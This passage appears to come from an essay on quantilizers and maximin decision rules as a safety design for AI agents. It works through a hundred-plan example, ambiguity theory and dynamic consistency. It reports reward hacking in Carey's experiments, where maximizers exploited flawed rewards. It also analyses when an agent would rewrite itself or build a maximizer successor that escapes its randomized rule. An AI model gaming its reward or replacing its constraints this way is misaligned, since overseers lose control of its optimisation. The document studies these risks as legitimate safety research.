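Some quantilizer therefore always has the best guarantee, and *U* and *k* determine which one. A designer can also use the theorem without knowing *k*. MIRI explains that the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has the highest expected utility among rules whose expected cost is never more than ten times that of the base distribution.

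### The hundred plans under maximin

In the hundred-plan example, hidden costs average at most 0.5 per plan (*k* = 0.5), so they total at most 50. In the worst case, all 50 units fall on the top *n* plans, and an agent that picks uniformly at random from those plans loses 50/*n* on average.

| Plans in the draw | Expected utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 100 only (maximizer) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
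| Top 5 | 98 | 10 | 88 |
| Top 9 | 96 | 5.56 | 90.44 |
| Top 10 (*q* = 0.1) | 95.5 | 5 | 90.5 |
| Top 11 | 95 | 4.55 | 90.45 |
| Top 20 | 90.5 | 2.5 | 88 |
| All 100 (imitator) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

The guarantee is highest with ten plans. The top nine have a total utility of 864, and subtracting the 50 units of hidden cost leaves 814, or 90.44 per plan. Plan 91 is worth more than that, so including it raises the average to 90.5. Adding plan 90 as well would lower the average, because it is worth less than 90.5.

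No other lottery can guarantee more than 90.5. Suppose hidden flaws reduce the value of plan 100 by 9.5, plan 99 by 8.5, and so on down to 0.5 for plan 91. These reductions add up to exactly 50, and they leave each of the ten plans with a true value of 90.5 and every other plan with 90 or less. The agent then cannot get more than 90.5 on average, whatever it does.

This reverses the agent's attitude to rewriting itself. An expected-utility agent gains half a unit by dropping plan 91 from the draw, but the maximin agent's guarantee falls by about 0.06. Replacing the lottery with plan 100 reduces the guarantee by 40.5. The agent turns down both edits for the ordinary reason that they make things worse by its own standard, and nobody has to build the lottery into it or forbid it to change. (Whether it still follows the draw after seeing the result is a separate problem.)

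The lottery is also the one the designer wanted. Unlike an agent facing a saboteur, this agent has a reason to stay close to the base distribution, because that distribution appears in the bound.

### Concave scores and sets of utility functions

The maximin agent has no single utility function that it maximizes, but it does have a consistent score for every lottery. *Infrafunctions Proofs* studies such scores in general. An infrafunction is a score *h* on lotteries that is concave, meaning that for any lotteries *S* and *T* and any *t* between 0 and 1,

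*h*(*tS* + (1 − *t*)*T*) ≥ *t h*(*S*) + (1 − *t*) *h*(*T*).

When the score *h* is concave, a mixture of options scores at least as high as the average of their individual scores. Under expected utility, the two are always equal, so the graph of *h* is a tilted plane whose highest point is at a corner, where the agent takes one option with certainty. Other concave scores can peak in the interior, where the agent randomizes.

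The main theorem is that, under a mild continuity condition, every concave score equals a worst case over some set *F* of utility functions:

*h*(*S*) = min over *V* in *F* of E*ₛ*[*V*].

(Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no member of *F* reaches.) A worst case is concave because, under any one function *V*, a mixture of two lotteries scores the average of their two scores, and neither of those can be below that lottery's own worst case. Conversely, a concave score can be written as a worst case. Flat boards can rest on the hill from above, one touching it at each point. Each board is the graph of an expected utility, and the lowest board at any point gives the height of the hill. An agent whose concave score peaks at a lottery therefore behaves as if it were planning for the worst of several utility functions, even if its designer never thought of it that way.

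The Ball Theorem in the same collection shows how the size of possible errors determines how much the agent randomizes. The agent's recorded utility is *U*, and it thinks the true function could be any *V* that satisfies

(E*_D*[|*U* − *V*|*ᵖ*])^(1/*p*) ≤ ε,

where *p* is at least 1. The functions that pass this test form a "ball" of radius ε around *U*. The worst case over the ball is the lottery's expected utility minus a penalty for departing from *D*. The best lottery gives each option a probability proportional to

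*D(a)* × max(*U(a)* − *b*, 0)^(*p*−1),

where *b* is a threshold that depends on ε. When *p* = 1, the exponent is zero, so every option above the threshold keeps its base proportions and the agent is a quantilizer. A larger *p* makes big errors on single options harder to fit inside the ball, and the agent concentrates on the top of the ranking. With ε = 0.5, the hundred plans give these results:

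| *p* | What the agent assumes | Largest error on one plan | Best rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average error at most 0.5 | 50 | Even draw from plans 91 to 100 | 90.5 |
| 2 | Root-mean-square error at most 0.5 | 5 | Plans 100, 99, 98 and 97 with probabilities of about 42%, 31%, 19% and 8% | 96.26 |
| ∞ | No error above 0.5 | 0.5 | Plan 100 every time | 99.5 |

The last row shows that uncertainty about the utility function doesn't by itself justify a lottery, even for an agent that plans for the worst case. It must also be possible for the errors to be concentrated on a few plans. *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the formula for the best lottery only at "a physics level of rigor", but Taylor's theorem settles the case *p* = 1.

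### When a lottery beats every fixed choice

Researchers in planning under uncertainty have asked the same question outside AI alignment. In *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) looked for general conditions under which a random decision beats every deterministic one when no opponent reacts to it.

If the probabilities are known, randomizing usually doesn't help. It can't help when the decision maker never rates a random draw between two options above the better option, which is true of expected utility and of most standard measures of financial risk. In one exception, a manager scores projects by expected value minus a penalty for results below the average. The best single project scores 0.53. Two others score 0.52 and 0.15, but choosing between those two with a fair coin scores 0.57, and the best lottery over all the projects scores 0.69.

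For nearly every measure of risk, randomizing helps in some decisions where the probabilities are themselves uncertain and the decision maker plans for the worst of them. Delage and colleagues prove this with an urn that contains balls of several colors in unknown proportions. A player names a color and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colors match and winning $1 otherwise. Whatever color the player names, every ball might have that color, so the worst case is a certain loss. If there are ten colors and the player names one at random, the chance of a match is 1/10 whatever the urn contains, and the player expects to win 80 cents. The theorem does not show that randomizing helps in every decision.

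The gains from randomizing can be large. In another version of the project example, the odds of success are uncertain, but the total uncertainty is limited, so it can't ruin all the projects at once. The best single project guarantees an expected $0.50 million, while the best lottery over three projects guarantees $1.48 million. The gains are smaller in *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020), where a planner chooses which parts of an opponent's network to block. The average improvement in worst-case risk grew with the uncertainty, reaching 4.67%.

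Delage and colleagues also show that if an agent can blend its options and its measure of risk favors diversification, some blend is at least as good as any lottery. Suppose the hundred plans were investments whose hidden costs shrank in proportion to the money invested. Putting a tenth of the money into each of plans 91 to 100 would then guarantee 90.5, the same as the quantilizer's lottery, so a worst-case agent would have no reason to prefer the lottery. Many options can't be blended, though. An agent can't build a tenth of each of ten bridges, for example.

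### Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the utility function never omits anything good. Carey extends it to implicit rewards that can be positive up to a limit *c*, which lowers the guarantee by a further (1 − *q*)*c/q*. Suppose each of plans 1 to 90 has half a unit of hidden benefit, 45 units in all. Plans 91 to 100 could then have 95 units of hidden harm between them and still satisfy the bound, because the total would be −50. The quantilizer's largest expected loss rises from 5 to 9.5. The best guarantee it can now achieve is about 86.9, by drawing from the top 14 plans.

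If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, a quantilizer is no longer the best choice. Suppose no plan can hide more than 20 units of harm. Plans 91 to 100 might all hide that much if plan 1 hides a large enough benefit. The maximizer is then guaranteed 80, the quantilizer 75.5 and an agent that imitates the base distribution 50. If a plan can hide up to 60 units of harm, the guarantees are 40, 35.5 and 50, respectively. Carey proves that in this setting either maximizing or imitating always has the best guarantee, and quantilizing falls short of it.

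If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation offers any guarantee. Suppose plan 1 has a hidden benefit of 1,000,000 and plan 100 a hidden harm of 1,000,050. A human who draws evenly from all the plans gets both equally often and loses half a unit on average. The quantilizer takes plan 100 one time in ten and never takes plan 1, so it loses about 100,000 on average. MIRI notes a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

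The Ball Theorem avoids this problem by assuming a limit on the average size of the errors, so hidden benefits can't offset hidden harms. This assumption is stronger than Carey's and harder to check, because the average outcome of human choices shows the net error but not how much good and bad have canceled out.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the program earned reward for moving right rather than finishing quickly. In Hopper, a robot earned reward for leaning forward rather than traveling. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which didn't penalize trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the designer didn't want. In all three tasks, programs trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it and performed badly by the true standard, while quantilizers did better.

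Quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, did much better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Video Pinball was the only task that met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, so in theory quantilizers should have done best there. Carey points out that the programs had only samples of human play and only approximated the quantilizer's lottery. The results are also weak evidence for randomness itself, because the Hopper program executed the average of its predicted movements instead of drawing one at random.

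### Where the bound comes from

The agent keeps randomizing because it believes the bound, so someone has to supply a true one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, objects that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also says that performance seems to improve as the designer raises the level of risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

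Rare disasters make the average hidden harm hard to estimate. Suppose plan 100 has a one-in-ten chance of causing 5,000 units of harm. Drawing evenly from the hundred plans will cause the disaster once in 1,000 draws on average, so the average hidden harm is 5, ten times the assumed bound. A designer who watches 1,000 draws still has a 37% chance of never seeing the disaster. If so, the agent will go on believing that its lottery guarantees an expected value of 90.5, when the true value is 45.5.

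The bound also has to cover whole courses of action. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the agent chooses one of the hundred plans on each of two days, and only certain combinations cause harm. There are 10,000 pairs of plans, so an average harm of 0.5 per pair allows a total of 5,000. If the agent quantilizes each day separately with *q* = 0.1, it always picks one of the 100 pairs that combine two top-ten plans. If all the harm comes from those pairs, the expected harm is 50. If the agent instead makes a single draw from the top tenth of all pairs, the expected harm is at most 5. For the same reason, the bound must include an option's later effects, including those of any new agent it creates.

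An agent can lose its reason to randomize as it learns, even if its goal and maximin rule stay the same. In the hundred-plan example, the best number of plans to draw from is roughly √(200*k*), which is 20 when *k* = 2 and 5 when *k* = 0.125. Once the agent is sure that hidden costs average less than 0.01, it takes plan 100 every time. It does the same if it inspects plan 100 and concludes that the plan has no hidden cost, since the plan then guarantees 100. A designer should welcome this change if the agent's conclusion is correct, but an agent that wrongly trusts its own inspection will stop randomizing when it most needs the protection.

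### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that plans for the worst may give up a lot to avoid something very unlikely. If the hidden costs are spread evenly over the hundred plans, the agent loses 4.5 units by guarding against an arrangement that didn't occur.

The agent considers only arrangements that fit the bound rather than assuming that everything will go wrong, so it gives up little by being cautious when the bound is tight. This is only part of the answer, because the agent also takes every arrangement within the bound equally seriously, however far-fetched, and that needs a defense.

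Delage and colleagues derive the worst-case rule from two conditions that look milder. The first is that an option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good under every possible probability distribution. The second is that an option is at least as good as another if its possible distributions of results are a subset of the other's, so that there is less uncertainty about it. Together, these conditions imply that a certain $1 is exactly as good as a payment of either $1 or $100 at completely unknown odds. The uncertain payment is at least as good by the first condition, because it never pays less than $1. The certain dollar is at least as good by the second, because getting $1 for sure is one of the uncertain payment's possible distributions. Anyone who would pay even a cent to exchange the certain dollar for the uncertain payment therefore rejects at least one of the conditions.

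Another defense of randomizing is that the search for high scores acts somewhat like an opponent, because it favors plans that the utility function overrates. This is a good reason to distrust plan 100, but not necessarily a reason to choose at random. If the agent can put probabilities on the errors, it can maximize expected utility and take a single plan every time. The defense works only if the agent knows that errors are likely among the highest-scoring plans but has no usable probabilities for where they are.

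A less pessimistic rule than the worst case might still favor randomizing. *Infrafunctions Proofs* shows that the worst case is one end of a range of ways to combine utility functions, with the ordinary average at the other end and the geometric mean in between. All of them produce concave scores. Suppose one option scores 9 and 1 on two functions and another scores 1 and 9. An even lottery between them has an expected score of 5 on both functions. Each option is worth 1 under the worst-case rule and 3 under the geometric mean, while the lottery is worth 5 under both. Only the ordinary average gives the options and the lottery the same value, 5.

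However, the geometric mean doesn't preserve the quantilizer's lottery. Suppose the agent considers a hundred equally likely hypotheses, each of which puts all 50 units of hidden harm on a different plan. Plan 100 is worth 100 under 99 of them and 50 under the other, so its geometric mean is about 99.3. Shifting even a little probability to any other plan lowers the score, so the agent takes plan 100 every time. This result depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If the designer subtracted 50 from every utility, plan 100 would be worth zero under one hypothesis, its geometric mean would be zero, and the agent would go back to randomizing.

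## Keeping to the draw once its result is known

Suppose the maximin agent from the hundred-plan example draws plan 93. The hidden costs still total at most 50 units, and the agent has learned nothing about where they lie. If it now recalculates the worst case, all 50 units could fall on plan 93, so that plan guarantees only 43, while plan 100 guarantees 50. A fresh draw from plans 91 to 100 guarantees 90.5, as the original draw did beforehand, so the agent draws again.

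The next result has the same drawback. Even plan 100 guarantees 40.5 less than another draw, so an agent that recomputes after every draw will keep drawing and never carry out a plan. A small penalty for each draw won't stop it. If every draw lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit, another draw is still worth 89.5, and after 100 draws the agent has lost 100 units, as much as its best plan could have earned.

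The lottery was best before the draw because it gave no single plan more than a tenth of the probability. Once the agent knows the result, one plan has all the probability. The agent's judgment before the draw (ex ante) therefore conflicts with its judgment afterward (ex post). This makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it does not later carry out the plan it judged best at the start.

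### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute agents

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe three ways to choose over time. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and treats them as limits on what it can plan now. A resolute agent, like Thornley's, sticks to the plan it made at the start.

Suppose the agent can draw at most three times. The myopic agent uses all three draws, since another draw always looks better than the plan it has. After the third, it compares the plans one by one and takes plan 100. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would ignore the result of the third draw. That makes the third draw pointless, and therefore the second and first as well, so it takes plan 100 immediately and has a guarantee of 50. The resolute agent draws once, carries out plan 93 and keeps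 the guarantee of 90.5 that it had at the start.

The sophisticated agent can do better if it can commit itself in advance. Handing the draw to a machine that carries out the result automatically would raise its guarantee by 40.5 units. It could also arrange not to see the result until the plan is finished. Bradley and Stefánsson note that agents who value randomizing will sometimes avoid information in this way, and they don't consider it irrational. The agent doesn't object to information in general, but learning the result too early would defeat the purpose of the draw. However, an agent carrying out a long plan will probably notice which plan was drawn, and can then abandon it.

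According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. If those theorists are right, the agent needs a reason to prefer plan 93 when the time comes, and its earlier intention to keep the plan isn't enough.

### One treat and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a choice with the same structure. A decision maker can give a good to one person, give it to another, or toss a fair coin between them. She doesn't mind who ends up with it, yet many people would say she should toss the coin, because it gives both people a chance. Expected utility theory can't accommodate a preference for the coin toss if outcomes specify only who gets the good, because a toss between tied options is worth no more than either option.

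In 1989, Mark Machina, also an economist, turned this into a puzzle about time. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss, since his mother said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and she now faces that choice.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would not be fair. If the mother tosses again when Abigail wins but not when Benjamin wins, Benjamin's overall chance is three-quarters and Abigail's is one-quarter. Similarly, if the agent draws again after plan 93 but would have kept any other result, plan 93's overall probability falls from 10% to 1%, and each of the other nine plans' rises to 11%.

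They explain this by saying that chances have value in themselves and that this value has diminishing returns, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose a chance *p* of getting the treat is worth √*p* to a child. Giving it to Abigail outright then has a total value of 1. A fair coin toss has a total value of √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, and the procedure with the extra toss has a total value of √0.25 + √0.75, or about 1.37. The mother should therefore toss the coin once and keep to the result.

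Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a case where following the result of a coin toss is harder. The decision maker can give a good to Robin, or toss a coin between two other people, in which case the winner gets slightly less than Robin would have. The toss may look better beforehand because it spreads the chances, but afterward giving the good to Robin looks better because Robin would get slightly more than the winner. But if the decision maker would always give it to Robin after the toss, the other two never had a chance.

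A sophisticated agent might conclude that it should give the good to Robin and skip the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people regularly use coins to treat each other fairly and then stick to the result. If a chance benefits someone even when they lose, overruling the coin would take that benefit away. The decision maker therefore still has a reason to obey after the toss and can foresee that she will. Bradley and Stefánsson call this "wise choice", the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's term for being both sophisticated and resolute.

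Obeying the coin conflicts with consequentialism, which in this literature is the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A person could avoid the conflict by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat after her mother overruled the coin" count as different outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this as a formal solution but doubt that it preserves the idea behind consequentialism.

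Their defense doesn't transfer directly to the agent with plan 93. That agent randomizes because it doesn't know where the harm is, and no plan benefits from having had a chance. For uncertainty of this kind, Bradley and Stefánsson reject resolute choice. Their example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. A bet on red has a known chance of one-third. If the bettor learns that the ball is not green, the chance of red could be anything from one-third to 1. They argue that a bettor who then stuck to the original plan would be ignoring a change in what they know.

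This objection is weaker against keeping plan 93. The bettor who learns that the ball is not green should revise their beliefs about the ball, but the agent has no new evidence to ignore, because the draw's result doesn't indicate where the hidden costs might be. The agent still needs a positive reason to keep the plan, though, and fairness is not one.

### Raiffa's coin

Economists have argued since 1961 about whether randomizing protects against unknown probabilities. They call this uncertainty ambiguity, and they describe people who prefer bets with known odds as ambiguity averse. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, explains the dispute with an urn of ten balls, black and yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on either color pays 1 if it wins. The alternative is a lottery with a known 50% chance of paying slightly less than 1, say 0.98.

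An agent that plans for the worst, like the player in Delage and colleagues' urn game, expects to lose either bet, so it values each bet at 0 and the lottery at 0.49. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that nobody should choose the lottery. The agent can instead toss a fair coin and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. It then wins with probability one-half whatever the urn contains, so the coin toss is worth 0.5, more than the lottery.

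As Bade points out, Raiffa's argument assumes that the agent will place the bet the coin selects. If the coin lands heads, that bet is on black, and the urn may still contain only yellow balls. The bet is again worth 0 and the lottery 0.49, so an agent that recomputes takes the lottery. The same thing happens after tails.

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, traces the problem to the order of events. If the coin lands before the ball is drawn, the agent faces the ambiguity again as soon as it sees the coin. Tossing the coin after the draw removes the ambiguity. If the agent has placed a bet on each color and the later toss decides which bet counts, it has a 50% chance of winning whatever the ball's color.

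*Randomization and dynamic consistency* (Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger, 2015) shows that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to ex ante randomization, which happens before the ambiguous facts are revealed. Such an agent can still strictly prefer some ex post randomization, which happens afterward. This is little help with the hundred plans, because hidden costs usually appear only once a plan is under way, after the agent has chosen it.

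Their result seems to rule out the maximin agent's lottery. It also seems to contradict *Infrafunctions Proofs*, which contains a theorem that an agent with a concave score can prefer a lottery and remain dynamically consistent.

### Whether nature moves before or after the draw

The agent may have been wrong to value the lottery at 90.5 before the draw. It got that figure by averaging over the ten possible results for each arrangement of hidden costs, then taking the lowest average. If the agent instead finds the worst arrangement separately for each result, plan 91 is worth 41, plan 92 is worth 42, and so on up to 50 for plan 100. These values average 45.5, so the lottery is worse than taking plan 100 outright, which is worth 50.

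Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, develop a theory in which the agent imagines the coin resolving before the urn. Suppose a cautious agent values a $10 bet on either color at $3. If it imagines the urn resolving first, Raiffa's coin gives it an even chance of $10 whichever color is drawn, which is worth $5. If it imagines the coin resolving first, either result leaves it with an ambiguous bet worth $3, so the coin adds no value. Monet and Vergopoulos consider both orders equally plausible and note that many decision problems don't specify which one applies.

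Saito allows for agents between these extremes. A number δ measures how much protection an agent thinks ex ante randomization gives. Applied to the hundred plans, his formula values the even draw over plans 91 to 100 at

δ × 90.5 + (1 − δ) × 45.5.

The agent agrees with Raiffa if δ = 1 and sees no benefit in randomizing if δ = 0. It prefers this draw to plan 100 when δ is above 0.1, so it doesn't have to accept much of Raiffa's argument to want a lottery.

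Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain why randomizing gives only partial protection against ambiguity. In their model, nature chooses a scenario before the agent acts and a probability law from within that scenario afterward. Randomizing protects against the first choice, which can't depend on the result of the draw, but not against the second.

Suppose nature decides before the draw whether the harm lies among plans 91 to 95 or 96 to 100, and decides after the draw where in that group to put it. The agent draws a plan from the affected group half the time, and when it does, nature puts all 50 units on that plan. The expected harm is 25, so the lottery guarantees an expected value of 70.5.

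A flaw in a plan usually exists before the draw, as when a bridge design has a weak joint, and in that case 90.5 is the right figure. If the harm comes from someone who sees the chosen plan and reacts to it, the right figure is 45.5. But even if the flaw existed before the draw, the agent doesn't know where it is after drawing plan 93, so it can still recompute and change its mind.

### An update that counts the other branches

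*Infrafunctions Proofs* addresses this with a rule for updating a concave score, which is a worst case over a set *F* of possible utility functions (see the previous section). The rule keeps a record of the value each utility function assigns to the other branches, meaning the courses of events that would have followed other results. Without this record, the agent would discard everything that can no longer happen and find the worst case for the present choice alone, which would make it draw forever.

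Suppose the agent reaches the present branch with probability *r* and chooses a lottery *S* there. Its updated score is

min over *V* in *F* of (*r* × E*ₛ*[*V*] + *C(V)*).

Here *C(V)* is what the other branches contribute to the expected value of *V*. The agent's present choice can't change it, so it is fixed for each *V*, but it differs from one *V* to another.

After the agent draws plan 93, *r* is 0.1. The other nine results would have led to the other nine plans, whose utilities total 862, so they contribute 86.2 before any harm. That contribution stays at 86.2 if all the harm is on plan 93, but falls to 81.2 if it is all on plan 100, because one of the nine branches then loses 50 units. The table adds what the agent's present choice contributes.

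| Choice after drawing plan 93 | If plan 93 has all the harm | If plan 100 has all the harm | Guarantee over all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep plan 93 | 86.2 + 4.3 = 90.5 | 81.2 + 9.3 = 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Take plan 100 | 86.2 + 10 = 96.2 | 81.2 + 5 = 86.2 | 86.2 |
| Draw again | 86.2 + 9.05 = 95.25 | 81.2 + 9.05 = 90.25 | 90.25 |

Keeping plan 93 is now the best choice. The risk that plan 93 is flawed is acceptable because the flaw would harm only this branch. Switching to plan 100 would expose two branches out of ten to a flaw in that plan. Drawing again is worse than keeping plan 93 for the same reason, though by only a quarter of a unit, because it makes nine of the plans slightly too likely.

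The theorem applies at any later point in the agent's history. If the agent chooses by its updated score from then on, its whole course of action rates at least as high on the original score as it would if the agent switched to any other score. The other scores include ordinary utility functions, so before the draw the agent has no incentive to turn its later self into an expected-utility maximizer.

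The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the rule. With the other branches held fixed, the updated score of a present choice is the original score of the whole policy that includes it, so whatever maximizes one also maximizes the other. The theorem therefore shows that the rule is coherent, but it doesn't give an independent argument for caring about the other branches.

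The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent should always obey a draw, because the best choice depends on what the agent would have done after other results. Suppose the agent draws plan 93 but would have taken plan 100 after any of the other nine results. Its policy already gives plan 100 a 90% probability, so it should avoid plan 100 in this branch. It should take plan 99 instead of keeping plan 93, because that raises the overall guarantee from 54.3 to 54.9.

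Drawing again can be the best choice too. If the agent would have drawn a second time after every other result, doing the same after plan 93 keeps the lottery even and the guarantee at 90.5. Keeping plan 93 would raise its overall probability to 19% and lower the guarantee to 85.75. An agent that always draws twice is therefore as consistent as one that always draws once. Even a tiny penalty for drawing favors a single draw, but the agent has to settle this when it chooses its whole policy, because it can't work out the answer from the present branch alone.

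### Why the two results don't conflict

Monet and Vergopoulos identify three premises behind the result that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to ex ante randomization. In terms of the hundred plans, they are:

- Dynamic consistency: if one policy is at least as good as another after every result of the draw, it is at least as good before the draw.
- Consequentialism: after the draw, the agent compares policies only by what they lead to in the branch that it is in.
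- Independence: learning the result of the draw doesn't change how the agent ranks the plans themselves.

Together, the three premises rule out a strict preference for the lottery. If the draw gives plan 93, consequentialism makes the lottery equivalent to plan 93. By independence, the agent still ranks plan 100 above plan 93, as it did before the draw, because 50 is more than 43. The same reasoning applies to plans 91 to 99, and if the draw gives plan 100, the two policies lead to the same plan. Taking plan 100 outright is therefore at least as good as the lottery after every result, so by dynamic consistency it is at least as good before the draw. But the maximin agent values the lottery at 90.5 and plan 100 at 50, so it can't satisfy all three premises.

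The update rule keeps dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism, since the agent's choice after drawing plan 93 depends on what it would have done after drawing another plan. *Infrafunctions Proofs* and Kelsey and colleagues start from different premises, so both can be right.

Bade shows that the agent has to give up independence as well. Her model already allows preferences after the draw to depend on the agent's earlier plan, but she proves that a dynamically consistent, ambiguity-averse agent must still behave like an expected-utility agent if learning a random result never changes its ranking of the fixed options. The update rule avoids this conclusion because it makes plan 93 better than plan 100 after the draw, when plan 100 was better before. The draw is still statistically independent, since it provides no evidence about hidden costs. The ranking changes because each plan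 would now add a different amount to the risks that the agent takes in other branches.

Bade prefers a different compromise, which she calls semi-consistency. A semi-consistent agent follows through on its plans when it learns something about the world, but doesn't change its ranking of options when it learns the result of an independent random draw.

She requires consistency about the world because, without it, information can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent can bet on an event with a known probability of 0.6, or take the lottery worth 0.49. Before choosing, it sees one of two signals. One appears if the event happens and a ball from the ambiguous urn is yellow, or if the event doesn't happen and the ball is black. The other appears in the remaining cases. Because the mix of balls is unknown, either signal leaves the agent unsure how likely the event is. It may then take the lottery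 whichever signal it sees, although it would have done better to ignore the signal and bet.

A semi-consistent agent avoids that mistake, but it doesn't keep the designer's lottery. Bade proves that such an agent randomizes only among plans that are best when considered individually. In the hundred-plan example, only plan 100 qualifies, so the agent always takes it and is guaranteed 50. A designer who wants the draw to last therefore needs an agent whose ranking of plans depends on the draw, the feature Bade wanted to avoid.

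She also proves that an observer can't recognize ambiguity aversion from the choices of a fully consistent agent, because some expected-utility agent could have made the same choices. In the hundred-plan example, suppose an expected-utility agent thinks that a single plan has all 50 units of harm. It gives plan 100 a 19% probability of being that plan, and the probability falls by two percentage points per plan to 1% for plan 91. Each of these ten plans then has an expected value of 90.5, so an even draw among them is one of the agent's best choices.

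However, the two agents would react differently to an edit that removed the draw. The expected-utility agent would be just as happy to take plan 100 every time, while the maximin agent's guarantee would fall by 40.5 units. So an agent that draws evenly and carries out the result would not necessarily protect the draw.

### Update or commitment?

An agent that follows the update rule doesn't need to force itself to keep to the draw, because when the time comes it ranks plan 93 above plan 100, using the same set of utility functions as before. This makes it different from someone who wants to break a promise but can't. Bade cites earlier work by Hanany and Klibanoff on rules of this kind, in which preferences after an event depend on the agent's earlier plan, so the idea isn't unique to infrafunctions.

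But the rule doesn't update on evidence in the usual sense. Suppose the agent that drew plan 93 and another that never held a lottery both have to choose between plans 93 and 100, and know the same things about hidden costs. The first takes plan 93, while the second takes plan 100, which guarantees 7 units more. The agents differ only in what would have happened if the draw had gone another way. This makes the rule a form of resolute choice, with the commitment built into how the agent scores its options. It resembles the updateless version of Sally the Satisficer, which follows the strategy that looked best before the coin toss.

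Many people would find this hard to accept. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) found that ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. The commitment can also leave the agent worse off. If plan 93 turns out to have all the harm, the agent ends with 43 when it could have had 100. The guarantee of 90.5 applied only to the average over the ten possible results, not to this one.

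The other branches are sometimes real. Suppose ten copies of the agent divide plans 91 to 100 among themselves, one plan each. The plans have a total utility of 955, and the harm takes away at most 50 of it, so the copies average at least 90.5. If every copy switched to plan 100, all ten might lose 50 units and average 50. The copy with plan 93 therefore has reason to consider what the others are doing. An agent that draws only once has no such copies, so it has the same reason only if it cares about its policy as a whole.

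A designer has an easier choice than the agent because the designer chooses before the draw. At that point the designer wants the guarantee of 90.5, and an agent that recomputed afterward would guarantee only 50. A maximin agent thinking ahead would agree. If it expects to recompute later, installing the update rule raises its guarantee from 50 to 90.5, so its incentive to modify itself favors the draw, while an expected-utility agent's incentive is against it.

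This incentive depends on when the agent considers changing its rule. If it first does so after drawing plan 93, and looks only at the present branch, the update rule seems to lower its guarantee from 50 to 43. It would then have no reason to adopt the rule for this draw, although it might still adopt it for later ones. A designer who relies on the agent to adopt the rule by itself therefore needs it to consider the change before the first draw that matters.

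An agent that keeps to the draw can still act on evidence. If it inspects plan 93 before starting and finds all 50 units of harm there, it knows that plan 100 is harmless and should take it. The agent could have adopted a policy from the start of drawing a plan, inspecting it and replacing it if it proves harmful, which is better than obeying the draw blindly. The theorem in *Infrafunctions Proofs* doesn't cover such discoveries, because it assumes that no observation can remove the agent's doubt about its utility function. In practice, the agent would have to distinguish a real discovery about plan 93 from the mere fact that the draw selected it, and if it wants to switch to plan 100, it may be too quick to believe that it has found a flaw.

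## Whether successors inherit the random rule

An agent that always follows its random draws can still end random choice, because one of the acceptable options may be to build a maximizer.

### Building a maximizer as one of the options

A satisficer can accept a maximizer as its successor, since a maximizer will reach the satisficer's threshold. A meliorizer, a design described in Arbital's *Other-izing*, can accept one too. It keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility, so a meliorizer whose current policy is the lottery worth 95.5 will accept a successor that always takes plan 100.

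Yudkowsky thinks quantilizers are different. He wrote on Arbital that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer, or to build a more powerful optimizer, because it acts as if an opponent could make any initially improbable outcome terrible. If nobody was likely to build a maximizer, outcomes that contain one are improbable, so the quantilizer mostly avoids them.

The claim is correct when maximizers are rare in the base distribution. Plans that build a maximizer are likely to rank above all other plans, because a maximizer is good at raising the recorded utility. The quantilizer can raise their total probability by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Suppose they do rank highest and *q* = 0.1. If their total base probability is 0.001, the quantilizer builds a maximizer 1% of the time. If it is 0.1, they fill the top tenth of the distribution, and the quantilizer builds a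 maximizer every time.

| Base probability of building a maximizer | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Where the table shows 100%, the quantilizer is worse than a satisficer, which might at least happen to pick something else.

Even a 1% chance per decision is a lot for an agent that makes many decisions, because a maximizer won't turn itself back into a quantilizer. After 200 separate draws, the chance that the agent has built a maximizer is about 87%, compared with 18% for an agent that imitates the base distribution. Making a single draw over whole courses of 200 decisions doesn't help. Courses that include building a maximizer have a base probability of 18%, so if they rank highest, they fill the top tenth and the agent is certain to choose one.

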